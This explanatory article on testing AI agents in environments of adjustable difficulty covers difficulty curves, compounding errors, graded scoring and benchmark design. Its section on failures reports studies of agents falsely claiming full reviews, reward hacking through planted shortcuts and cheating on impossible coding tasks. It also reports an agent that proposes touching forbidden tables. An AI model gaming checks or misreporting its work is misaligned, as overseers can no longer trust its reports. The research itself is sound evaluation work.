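# Testing AI agents by making their environments harder: how it is done and what the results mean

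## What it means to make an environment harder

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using the result of each action to decide what to do next. Most agents today combine a large language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions. Agents write code, operate websites and play games, and the people who build or use them need to know how hard a task the agents can handle. One way to find out is to put an agent in an environment with adjustable difficulty, raise the difficulty in steps, and record where and how the agent starts to fail.

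The environment is the world the agent acts in, with its states, rules, tools and information. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts everything outside the agent as part of the environment, including users and other agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of states and a set of actions, together with a transition rule, a reward function and an observation function. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state after an action, the reward function scores the action, and the observation function determines what the agent sees. The agent usually cannot see the state itself, so it has to choose actions based on what it has seen and done so far. Making an environment harder means changing some of these parts, such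 as by adding states between start and goal or hiding information, while keeping the task recognisably the same.

### A timetable with gaps

For example, an agent might have to fill the empty slots in a course timetable of five days with seven periods each. Most slots already hold a course. For each empty slot, the agent gets 25 candidate courses, of which exactly one is right. Some rules apply to a single slot, such as a maximum course price of 460, and others to the whole timetable, such as a minimum of 85 credits and a cap on the total price. The agent can filter the candidates, place a course, and check whether the rules hold, but the check returns only yes or no. The tester makes the task harder by increasing the number of empty slots from 1 to 5 and then to 15, without changing the rules or tools.

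Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, built a benchmark on this task, with 1 to 21 empty slots and with versions about meals, travel and other subjects. One concrete timetable, with its gaps and candidates, is an instance. The number of empty slots is a difficulty parameter: a setting that the tester changes to make the task harder. AgentCE-Bench also lets the tester vary the number of decoys, which are candidates that satisfy the rules of their own slot but break a rule of the whole timetable. Slots and decoys do different work. Without decoys the agent can settle every slot by that slot's own rules, so 15 gaps are the one-gap problem fifteen times over. With decoys it has to keep the whole timetable in view. (Yang and colleagues reserve the word "difficulty" for decoys and call the slot count the "horizon", a reminder to check what a benchmark's labels refer to.)

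An agent's difficulty curve plots its success rate against the difficulty parameter. The curve can fall even when no single step gets harder, because a longer task has more steps to get right. An agent that fills each slot correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes a timetable with 1 gap 95 percent of the time, one with 5 gaps 77 percent of the time and one with 15 gaps 46 percent of the time. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), which now includes 2026 models, tests planning in grid worlds. As the shortest solution lengthened from about 7 actions to about 37, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99.7 percent to 92.9, 76.9, 48.1 and finally 22.2 percent. A curve collapses when it falls to near zero beyond some level of difficulty. The curve for Opus 4.6 declined steeply but did not collapse, while those for the Llama and Qwen models did, with almost no successes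 beyond 15 actions.

Every such curve depends on the test conditions, which are the tools, scaffold, answer format and budget that the tester sets for the task. The budget is the most turns, tokens, time or money that the agent may use on one attempt (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Yang and colleagues allowed 600 steps per timetable and 16,384 tokens per response, and they counted a run as failed if it exceeded the token limit more than three times. A verifier, either a program or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. A short program can check the timetable because each instance has only one correct completion.

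The verifier can score pass or fail, or it can give partial credit, which is called graded scoring. An agent that fills 14 of 15 slots correctly scores 0 under pass/fail scoring and 14/15 under graded scoring. The choice matters most at the two ends of the scale. When nearly every agent passes, the scores give less information about how the agents differ, which is called a ceiling effect. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play puzzle games through a screen. When the agents could also run code, six of them solved every level in the easiest tiers, so their scores there were identical. On the harder tiers, their scores ranged from 56.8 to 90.0 percent.

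A floor effect is the same loss when nearly every agent fails. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents keep extending software that they wrote themselves, none of nine models solved 38 of the 69 tasks, so the benchmark also counts the share of steps passed. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) shows how much a graded score can recover:

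| Length of shortest solution | Attempts solved | Mean progress (partial credit) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 actions or fewer | 5 of 39 | 0.287 |
| 31 to 45 actions | 1 of 30 | 0.240 |
| 46 to 60 actions | 0 of 15 | 0.141 |
| 61 actions or more | 0 of 66 | 0.070 |

The last two rows have the same pass/fail count, but the graded score halves from one to the next. Partial credit can also mislead. In some of the games that Zhang and colleagues used, a move that looks like progress can make the level unsolvable, and the agent can still earn credit.

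### Three things called difficulty

People call an instance difficult for at least three reasons: its shortest solution is long, humans need a lot of effort to solve it, or the agents being tested often fail it. The first depends only on the problem itself. Solution length, human effort and agent failure rate need not increase together, as the puzzle game Sokoban shows.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. For *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle*, Jarušek and Pelánek (2010) put 35 puzzles online, all with four boxes and mazes of similar size, and logged 785 hours of play by almost three hundred people. The puzzles' median solving times ranged from one minute to nearly an hour. The length of the shortest solution explained little of this variation, and its correlation with solving time was 0.30. Two puzzles that look much alike took 3 minutes and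 54 minutes. The quicker one splits into two halves that a player can finish one after the other, while in the slower one the boxes get in each other's way throughout. Jarušek and Pelánek also mention small puzzles that take people hours but that a brute-force program solves quickly.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) went to the opposite extreme, with puzzles in which the player pushes one box to the end of a straight corridor. A person finds this trivial at any length. The three language models tested, all from 2025, got markedly worse once the solution passed about 25 moves, and they failed almost completely on long corridors. Monti and colleagues think this was mainly because the models lost count. Long corridors therefore combine long solutions and a very high failure rate with almost no human effort. The models had to write out the whole solution without seeing the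 board change, so the test measures planning rather than the performance of an agent in the full sense.

Current agents show the same kind of mismatch while acting. GPT-6 Astra solved a LongPuzzleBench level that took the human player 1,106 pointer presses. The same player finished the hard tier of another game, Bolt Unscrew, but no agent did. Only one person played these games, and someone else might have found other levels hard.

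It is less clear how often tasks that are harder in one sense are not harder in another. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a set of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found a weaker relationship between human and model difficulty. It estimated the difficulty of exam-style questions from many models' answers, using an item response model, which predicts success from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. These estimates correlated weakly with human measures of difficulty on one question set, and on another the correlations were mostly absent or negative. Both studies used single questions, so their results may not hold for tasks with many steps.

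Solution length makes a good horizontal axis because a program can often compute it before any agent has tried the task. Human effort is the basis of the time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The failure rate makes a poor definition of difficulty because it is what the tester wants to explain. If "difficult" just means that agents fail, the finding that agents fail on difficult instances is empty. A designer's intuition is also no substitute for measurement. In LLM-BabyBench, a larger grid with the same number of obstacles was easier. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 48.3 to 80.0 percent because the obstacles were more spread out and the routes were not proportionally longer.

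### Capability and performance

An agent's capability is what it can do under good conditions, but a tester observes only its performance, which is what it did in a particular test. The two can differ widely even when the task stays the same. In Multi-step SWE, Gemini 4 Argon solved 10.1 percent of tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 27.5 percent at least once when given several attempts.

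It is not always obvious which conditions are easier, because the same change can help one agent and hurt another. Zhang and colleagues ran the same agents with screen actions only and then with permission to write and run code as well. With code allowed, the share of objectives completed rose from 53.9 to 76.1 percent for Qwen3.8 Flash but fell from 45.0 to 39.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because Luna gave up on more attempts.

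*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) narrows down the cause of such a gap by giving language models planning tasks in two forms. Offline, the model read a description and returned a complete plan. Online, an agent acted step by step through tools, and a single forbidden action ended the attempt. A program checked every action against a hidden formal model of the task. Given enough budget, the online form cannot be harder, because the agent can spend a few calls reading the description, work out the whole plan as it would offline, and then carry it out. The budget of at least 20 calls, and at least three times the length of the shortest plan, left room for this. Yet the best offline configuration solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks, while no online agent solved more than 40 percent. Most failed online attempts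 ended in a forbidden action, and the agents seldom looked at the state before changing it. Many of the failures came from agents that acted without using the planning ability they had, so someone who saw only the online score might wrongly conclude that the models cannot plan such tasks.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability its makers say it measures. The timetable's construct validity depends on whether success falls with more gaps because planning gets harder or because something else grows too, such as the record of past steps that the agent has to reread.

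### Where the method comes from

The idea is older than language-model agents. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed a test for humans, animals and machines that adapts to whoever takes it. The test starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of a microsecond. After each environment, it multiplies the complexity level by 1 + *r*/2, where *r* is the agent's average reward on a scale from −1 to 1, so the level rises when the average reward is positive and falls when it is negative. The time limit grows by half each round, and no environment is used twice.

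Computerised tests for people already adapted in a similar way, but they based the difficulty of a question on the results of earlier test-takers. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a measure that did not depend on any population, so they proposed calculating complexity from the environment itself, roughly as the length of the shortest program that generates it, with an allowance for running time. They also recognised that a very intelligent agent with too few interactions in a complex environment can score like one that acts at random. Researchers later built a prototype, and *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concluded from the results that it did not measure intelligence properly.

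*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents bsuite, a set of small experiments for agents trained by trial, error and reward. Each experiment tests one ability and can be scaled up along one dimension. In the memory experiment, the agent sees one of two signals at the start and has to give the matching response *N* steps later, where *N* ranges from 1 to 100. One agent did well up to 30 steps and guessed beyond that, because its training procedure carried error signals back over exactly 30 steps. The drop in performance therefore showed a limit in how the agent had learned, rather than a sudden change in the environment after step 30.

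In the same year, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, sixteen games in which a program generates the levels. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several, but when the levels came in random order, it was clear that the agents had learned almost nothing general. Procgen has an easy and a hard setting, but each describes a whole distribution of levels, and difficulty varies so widely within both that a level from the hard setting can be easy.

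Benchmarks for language-model agents were mostly fixed collections of tasks. Yang and colleagues object that these collections mix tasks of different lengths and subjects, which an average score hides. In one customer-service benchmark, telecom tasks averaged 59.6 steps and retail tasks 26.6. Three models scored about 74 to 79 percent on retail and 34 to 49 percent on telecom. Those figures don't show whether the extra steps or the telecom setting caused the drop. An adjustable environment lets the tester change the number of steps while keeping the subject the same.

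The method returned in 2025 with LLM-BabyBench and, that June, a much-disputed set of puzzle experiments. By 2026 it had become an ordinary tool. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), for example, adds boxes to Sokoban and mines to Minesweeper to compare ways of training agents. Success rates fell for every method plotted, but at the hardest Sokoban setting the new method still succeeded 55.2 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent for the best alternative. Much of the demand comes from training. Huang and colleagues describe systems that keep an agent learning by raising or lowering task difficulty to suit its latest results, much as the 2010 test did. Less is known about how to check the difficulty itself. Li and colleagues found established ways to verify that an environment works correctly, but far less research on how to assess its complexity.

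## Deciding whether a harder environment is needed

A harder environment takes time to build and money to run, so a tester should know what it would add. One good reason to build one is to see how agents fail, which the tester can't do when every agent gets a perfect score (the ceiling effect). These agents may still make errors that are too rare to show up in a short task, and they may never have faced demands that arise only when a task has many interlocking parts. The other usual reason is to tell apart agents with the same perfect score, but the case for this is weaker than it seems.

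### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes *L* independent steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The agent then completes the task with probability *p* to the power *L*. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time on each step succeeds about 90 percent of the time over 10 steps and 37 percent over 100. An agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time succeeds about 99 percent of the time over 10 steps and 90 percent over 100. The gap between the two agents grows from 0.9 percentage points on a single step to about 54 over 100 steps.

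*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula also gives the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a success rate of 50 percent, that length is 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

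Telling these two agents apart reliably takes about as many steps with long tasks as with short ones. By a standard sample-size calculation, a tester needs about a thousand single-step trials per agent, or about a dozen trials of 100 steps. If compounding alone determined the results on long tasks, the tester could run the short test many times and calculate those results. The better reason to run long tasks is that this calculation is often wrong.

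### Where the formula breaks down

Sinha and colleagues tested the formula's assumptions with a task that needs no planning. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. With a steady accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

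To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text the model had to read was one cause. When they planted errors in the record, accuracy dropped further, so mistakes made later mistakes more likely. The planted errors did not lower the accuracy of models that reason before answering, so this effect may matter less for today's agents. The models were also much more accurate when they only looked up numbers or only added them than when they did both, which supports the point about combined demands.

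*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a sharper drop on a task where an agent follows a hidden chain and learns each link only by inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B solved every chain of 2 or 4 steps, 87 percent of those with 8 steps, and 13 percent of those with 16. Under the formula, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 87 percent at 8 steps implies 76 percent at 16. A test that stopped at 4 steps would have shown no sign of the drop. The models are old and mostly weak by current standards, so the numbers only illustrate how success can fall faster than the formula predicts.

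The formula assumes that steps are independent, so it can also underestimate an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. It can underestimate average performance when tasks differ in difficulty, too. Suppose an agent is right 99.9 percent of the time per step on half the tasks and 98.1 percent on the other half. Its average per-step accuracy is 99 percent, from which the formula predicts that it will complete 37 percent of 100-step tasks. It actually completes 53 percent, because it completes about 90 percent of the easier half.

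This makes it hard to infer from a difficulty curve how the risk of failure changes during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about as well as METR's own curve. By February 2026, Ord had concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that such curves cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of tasks with constant but different risks can produce exactly the same curve as tasks whose risk falls, or even rises, along the way. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, and Zhao found no evidence of falling risk when he used them. The constant-risk formula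 is a useful baseline, but finding out how an agent performs at 100 steps requires running it for that long.

### When the ranking changes

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) shows what harder levels can add to a ranking. The benchmark has 37 tasks set in small grid worlds, such as finding keys for coloured doors or herding sheep into a pen. Each task has four levels of difficulty, and every agent plays the same 25 generated instances at each level of each task, or 3,700 in all. The table gives average success rates for four agents. PPO is a standard algorithm for training a neural network by trial and error, and here it trained small networks on images of the grid. The fine-tuned Qwen model learned from examples of good moves, while GPT-5 mini and the plain Qwen model had no training on the tasks.

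| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | .647 | .467 | .369 | .303 |
| PPO | .606 | .277 | .160 | .104 |
| GPT-5 mini | .494 | .332 | .223 | .189 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | .445 | .259 | .110 | .098 |

PPO beats GPT-5 mini on the easy level and loses to it on the other three. Testing only on the easy level would therefore have ranked the two wrongly for the harder levels. But the harder levels did little to widen the gap between the best and worst agents. That gap is about 26 points on the hard level and about 20 on each of the other three.

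It is less clear why the ranking changes. The PPO row describes 148 separate networks, one for each task and level, each trained for two million steps. Its low expert score shows how little PPO learned about hard levels in that training, but not how a network trained on easy levels would perform on hard ones. GPT-5 mini received only the current state of the grid, with no record of its earlier moves, and could write at most 100 tokens per response. The levels also raise several difficulty parameters together, including grid size, number of objects, randomness and episode length. The success rates therefore show that expert instances are harder than easy ones, but not which parameter makes them harder.

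An environment can also be made too hard, because it separates agents only while some of them still succeed. On five of the reasoning tasks at the hard level, GPT-5 mini and two other inexpensive commercial models solved nothing. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) saw the same floor effect when they lengthened tasks in four domains for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. In three of the domains, the gap between models narrowed once success rates had collapsed.

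### Failures of a different kind

The second argument for harder environments, after ranking, is that hard tasks bring out failures that easy ones do not. The evidence for this is stronger for some kinds of failure than for others.

Broken constraints are the simplest case. Wang and colleagues sorted failures from more than 3,100 recorded runs into seven types and marked three as rare in short tasks: losing earlier information, building on an earlier mistake, and ignoring an instruction that is still in the record. In one of their examples, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on them. An agent is unlikely to forget an instruction in a task that ends three steps later. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label the failures, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 40. But their main chart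 divides the failures by domain rather than task length, so it doesn't show how much the types of failure change as tasks get longer.

Agents often falsely report that they have completed a task, but it is uncertain how this relates to the task's difficulty. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that were well within what each model could read. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4 percent of those runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. But the study did not vary the difficulty. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents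 declared they were finished after very little exploration. A tester should therefore look for false reports at every level of difficulty.

The evidence is more direct for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring rule while violating the purpose of the task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted two shortcuts in three puzzle games, a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code, and had a program record whenever an agent used one. They ran five models at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose with every level. Each combination had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough. In coding, *SpecBench* (2026) found that its measure of reward hacking grew with the size of the program the agent had to write. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points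 for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

Harder tasks do not always produce more gaming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports lower hacking rates on a harder set of programming problems and suggests that the hack itself was harder to carry out there. This fits the puzzle results if gaming depends on how hard the shortcut is compared with the honest solution. In the puzzle games, the honest solution got harder while the shortcut, a hidden file, stayed in the same place.

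In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) went as far as making tasks impossible to pass honestly. They altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions and told agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, where agents repair large software projects, but on only 2.9 percent of those from LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems. Both sets were impossible, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. The SWE-bench agents had more files and tools, and therefore more ways to cheat.

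The test conditions mattered just as much. When Zhong and colleagues made the prompt stricter on another version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent. On a version of the SWE-bench tasks, giving it the option to stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54 percent to 9 percent. Passes at the hard end of a difficulty curve need more checking than passes at the easy end, because cheating can keep the pass rate high after honest successes have dropped sharply.

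Failures on hard tasks may also be less consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working with the AI company Anthropic, split models' errors into bias and variance. If a model answers a question 30 times, its error is all bias when it always picks the same wrong option, but much of it is variance when its wrong answers are scattered. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which ranges from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

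The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Longer runs tend to come from harder tasks, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same SWE-bench task, recording which of the task's tests each attempt passed. Attempts with more actions than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones, although the two groups scored about the same. This is still a correlation, and an agent may take more actions because it is already lost. But the result is a reason to run the agent several times on each hard instance before describing how it fails, because it may fail differently on the next attempt.

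### When the scoring is at fault

The strongest case against making an environment harder comes from *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026), which re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and traced much of the saturation to pass/fail scoring rather than to easy tasks. An earlier paper, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), examined how the saturation of 60 benchmarks related to features such as their age, size and answer format, but not to how they score a run.

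Pass/fail scoring can be too coarse to detect small differences between agents, and the tests it relies on can be wrong. The ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, each solved between 76 and 80 percent of the tasks, and agents next to each other in the ranking were at most 1.4 points apart. The benchmark can reliably detect a difference of about 6.3 points, so the order of neighbouring agents is mostly noise. Stricter tests also rejected 17.7 percent of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the median agent. These problems are not a ceiling effect, since every agent still fails at least a fifth of the tasks.

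The other problem is that a pass/fail score gives no credit for exceeding the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which solutions earn points and can always be improved. Its official scores place the top ten models in three tiers, with no statistically significant differences within a tier. Dong and colleagues then counted a run as a pass if it at least matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into one tier, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant.

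A higher pass mark did not solve this, because any single pass mark separates only the agents whose ability is close to it. When the mark was the contest winner's score, the newer top ten split into two tiers, but 89 percent of the older models scored zero on everything. A mark chosen to separate the older models left the newer ones tied.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. It needs a baseline result *B*, a strong reference result *R*, such as an expert's, and the agent's own result *J*:

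score = log(*J*/*B*) / log(*R*/*B*)

A solution that is invalid or worse than the baseline scores 0. One that matches the reference scores 1, and the maximum score is 3. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at baseline and an expert's reference solution takes 25. An agent that reaches 50 seconds scores 0.5, one that reaches 25 scores 1, and one that reaches 6.25 scores 2. With a pass mark at the expert's time, the last two would both pass, and the difference between them would not be recorded.

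The logarithm gives every halving of the time the same credit, whatever the units. The cap keeps one odd task from dominating the average. In a benchmark about speeding up software, the expert had made one program only 0.1 percent faster, and without the cap that task alone would have accounted for a third of the total score. With the graded score, the top ten on ALE-Bench split into three tiers again.

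Sometimes the existing tests already measure how well an agent did but report only whether it passed. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the query but reports only whether the time met a threshold. Dong and colleagues changed 13 such tests to print the measured value and ran four models on them. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed equally often. On one task that all three always passed, the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus and 1.3 times for the other two. With only three attempts per task, these differences are clearer for single tasks than for an overall ranking.

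However, the remedy helps in few cases. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from three other agent benchmarks. On METR's tasks, fewer than 4 percent of runs beat the reference, so scores above it provided little extra information. On a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the leading models, and the graded score made them harder to tell apart.

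Raising a pass mark also differs from making an environment harder, because it requires a better result on the same problem, whereas a longer or more complicated problem places new demands on the agent. Dong and colleagues say they did not simulate the new tasks that a harder version of a benchmark would add. Their results weaken the case for replacing a benchmark whenever its leaders are tied, but they provide no evidence about whether an agent that can manage 10 steps can manage 100.

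### Choosing between harder tasks, finer scoring and more tasks

The choice depends first on what the tester wants to know. Testing how an agent handles longer or more interdependent work than the current test contains requires a harder environment. If an agent forgets an instruction after 80 steps, neither finer scoring of short tasks nor adding more of them will reveal it.

To find out which agent is better at the current kind of task, the tester should begin with existing runs. If agents can do better than a bare pass and the verifier can measure how much better, the tester should try finer scoring first, because it takes little work and may answer the question. If success rates are in the middle of the scale and the differences are too small to trust, the tester needs more tasks or more attempts. This can take many more tasks, because the smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional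 to the square root of their number. To detect a gap of 1.4 points rather than 6.3, SWE-bench Verified would need about twenty times as many. Adding tasks also doesn't fix a verifier that accepts wrong answers, which has to be repaired separately. Harder tasks are the right choice when nearly every agent passes and no correct answer can be better than another. When nearly every agent fails, the tester needs partial credit or easier levels.

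If every agent finds the one correct way to fill 5 gaps in a course timetable, none can do better, and more timetables of the same size would only confirm that the agents can fill them. The tester should then add gaps or decoys. But if several timetables satisfied the rules and the task were to find the cheapest, the verifier could compare their prices, and the agents might still get different scores with the same 5 gaps.

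## Choosing what to make harder

Adding gaps to the course timetable and adding decoys both lower an agent's success rate, but for different reasons. A tester should choose a difficulty parameter for the demand it places on the agent, and know what other demands it adds.

### Eight difficulty parameters

The table applies eight common parameters to the timetable. For each one, the last column gives an extra demand that can lower the success rate even when the agent handles the intended demand well.

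| Parameter | In the timetable | Intended demand | Unwanted demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | More gaps | Carrying a plan through | A longer record to reread and more output to write |
| Branching | More candidates per gap | Searching among options | Longer lists to read |
| Misleading options | More decoys | Checking each option against every rule | More checks, and so more steps |
| Hidden information | Rules the agent must ask for | Finding out what is missing | More turns, or guessing |
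| Dependencies | Courses that require earlier courses | Ordering steps and reusing results | More steps |
| Randomness | Tool calls that sometimes fail | Noticing failures and recovering | Luck, and retries that use up the budget |
| Irreversible actions | Placed courses that cannot be removed | Checking before acting | No chance to repair a small slip |
| Uncooperative user | A student who withholds or misstates requirements | Asking, verifying and refusing | Longer conversations and an unpredictable simulated user |

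The number of steps a task requires can differ from the number an agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions that made only two changes to the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. The horizontal axis of a difficulty curve should therefore show the steps a task requires, because plotting the steps an agent took would make failed attempts look like long tasks. The required output can also grow faster than the parameter being varied. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

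More branching makes a choice harder only if the agent can't easily rule out the new options. If a slot has 50 candidates instead of 25, but all the new ones cost more than the slot's limit, a price filter removes them. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated business and consumer software. GPT-5.5 solved 38 percent of the scheduling and allocation tasks, which offered about 8 tools on average, and 55 percent of the tasks with a simulated user, which offered about 65. The two groups differ in many other ways, but the number of tools is a poor guide to difficulty by itself.

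Both the number and the kind of distractors, or misleading options, affect how hard a task is. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), all six web agents searched less successfully as the number of plausible wrong items increased. *No More, No Less* (2026) varied how closely distractors in a command-line workspace matched the task. MiniMax-M2.7's resistance was 88 percent for distractors with no task-specific content, 68 percent for those that matched the workspace, and 50 percent for those that matched the task itself. A tester who adds distractors should generate them all in the same way, because otherwise their quality may change along with their number.

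Hidden information can be a fact or a rule. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the user has facts that the agent needs. Agents asked most of the expected questions on tasks they solved and far fewer on tasks they failed, although this doesn't prove that the missing questions caused the failures.

The mazes in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* hide rules instead, so the agent has to work out that a key opens a door and a switch opens a gate. Keys and switches take similar effort to use, but a key has the same colour as its door, while nothing in the picture links a switch to its gate. The models opened 15 doors but failed all 105 attempts at mazes with a switch and gate, even though they stood on a working switch in 38 of those attempts.

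Much of the difficulty in this test may have come from reading pictures rather than discovering the rule. The designers removed the text description of the maze so that the agents would have to infer the effects of their actions, but this also forced them to rely on pictures. In preliminary runs on other mazes, removing the text alone cut the number of solved attempts from 27 to 5 out of 45. Explaining every mechanism in the prompt while keeping the text didn't help, as the agents solved 25 of 45.

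Testers can easily confuse dependencies with length. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) sets its difficulty by the number of linked sub-problems, from 5 to 25, so harder instances have both more dependencies and more steps. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that long tool-use tasks should be treated as graphs of dependent steps rather than as longer versions of choosing one tool. To isolate the effect of dependencies, a tester could compare ten lookups that the agent can do in any order with ten in which each lookup needs the previous result.

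To test the effect of randomness, Yang and colleagues made tool calls fail with a probability of 10 or 30 percent. Qwen3.5-122B did worse at both rates, especially on timetables with many gaps and decoys. Failed calls also use up the budget. If each step is one call, a 30 percent failure rate leaves about 420 successful calls out of 600. To allow for 600 successful calls, the tester would have to raise the cap to about 857.

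The evidence on irreversible actions is indirect. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) built harder versions of the customer-service tasks in the τ²-Bench benchmark. In the airline and retail tasks, agents scored 16 to 31 percentage points lower on tasks where a large share of the required calls changed records than on tasks where most calls only read them. But many changes to records are easy to reverse, and the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would use the same tasks with and without an undo command.

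An uncooperative user adds a second source of variation, because another language model usually plays the user. On Keren and colleagues' harder airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 34 percent of the time when a copy of itself played the user and 56 percent of the time when GPT-5.2 did. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 50 tasks. Shen and colleagues also found that changing the simulated user shifted scores, but not the ranking of the three models they tested. A tester should therefore use the same simulated user at every level of difficulty.

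### Gaps and decoys in AgentCE-Bench

AgentCE-Bench, the source of the timetable example, combines two of these parameters on its grid of 5 by 7 slots. Yang and colleagues used six numbers of gaps, from 1 to 21, and nine decoy budgets (the total number of decoys in an instance), from 0 to 25. They tested each of the 54 combinations once in each of six domains: courses, meals, shopping, travel, staffing and computer parts. Each of the 13 models therefore attempted 324 instances.

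To build an instance, a program starts from a complete, correct grid and derives the rules for the whole grid from it. It then empties some slots, writes rules for each empty slot, and divides the decoy budget among some of them. With 5 empty slots and a budget of 15, for example, four slots might get 7, 5, 2 and 1 decoys, and the fifth none. Each decoy must satisfy its own slot's rules but break a rule for the whole grid when all later empty slots are filled with their correct items, whatever mix of correct items and decoys fills the earlier ones.

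This condition ensures there is only one solution. Any wrong grid that satisfies all the slot rules must contain at least one decoy. Every gap after the last decoy in the program's order holds its correct item, so the condition applies and the grid breaks a rule.

Suppose the correct timetable costs 10,850 and the cap is 10,895. One slot has a price limit of 460, and its correct course costs 379. A decoy that costs 440 meets the slot's limit but raises the total to 10,911. The running total stays below the cap while other slots are empty, so the agent may not notice the problem until the timetable is nearly full. The program first searches for decoys that are hard to notice early, but it loosens this criterion if it can't find one and eventually drops it. Two instances with the same decoy budget can therefore differ in how deceptive their decoys are.

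Each decoy replaces a candidate that breaks its own slot's rules, so every gap still has 25 candidates. This lets the tester add misleading options without making the lists longer. But the effect of a decoy budget depends heavily on the number of gaps. A gap with *d* decoys has *d* + 1 candidates that satisfy its slot rules. Multiplying these numbers gives the number of grids that satisfy every slot's rules:

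- 15 decoys in one gap leave 16 grids.
- 7, 5, 2 and 1 decoys in four gaps leave 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 grids.
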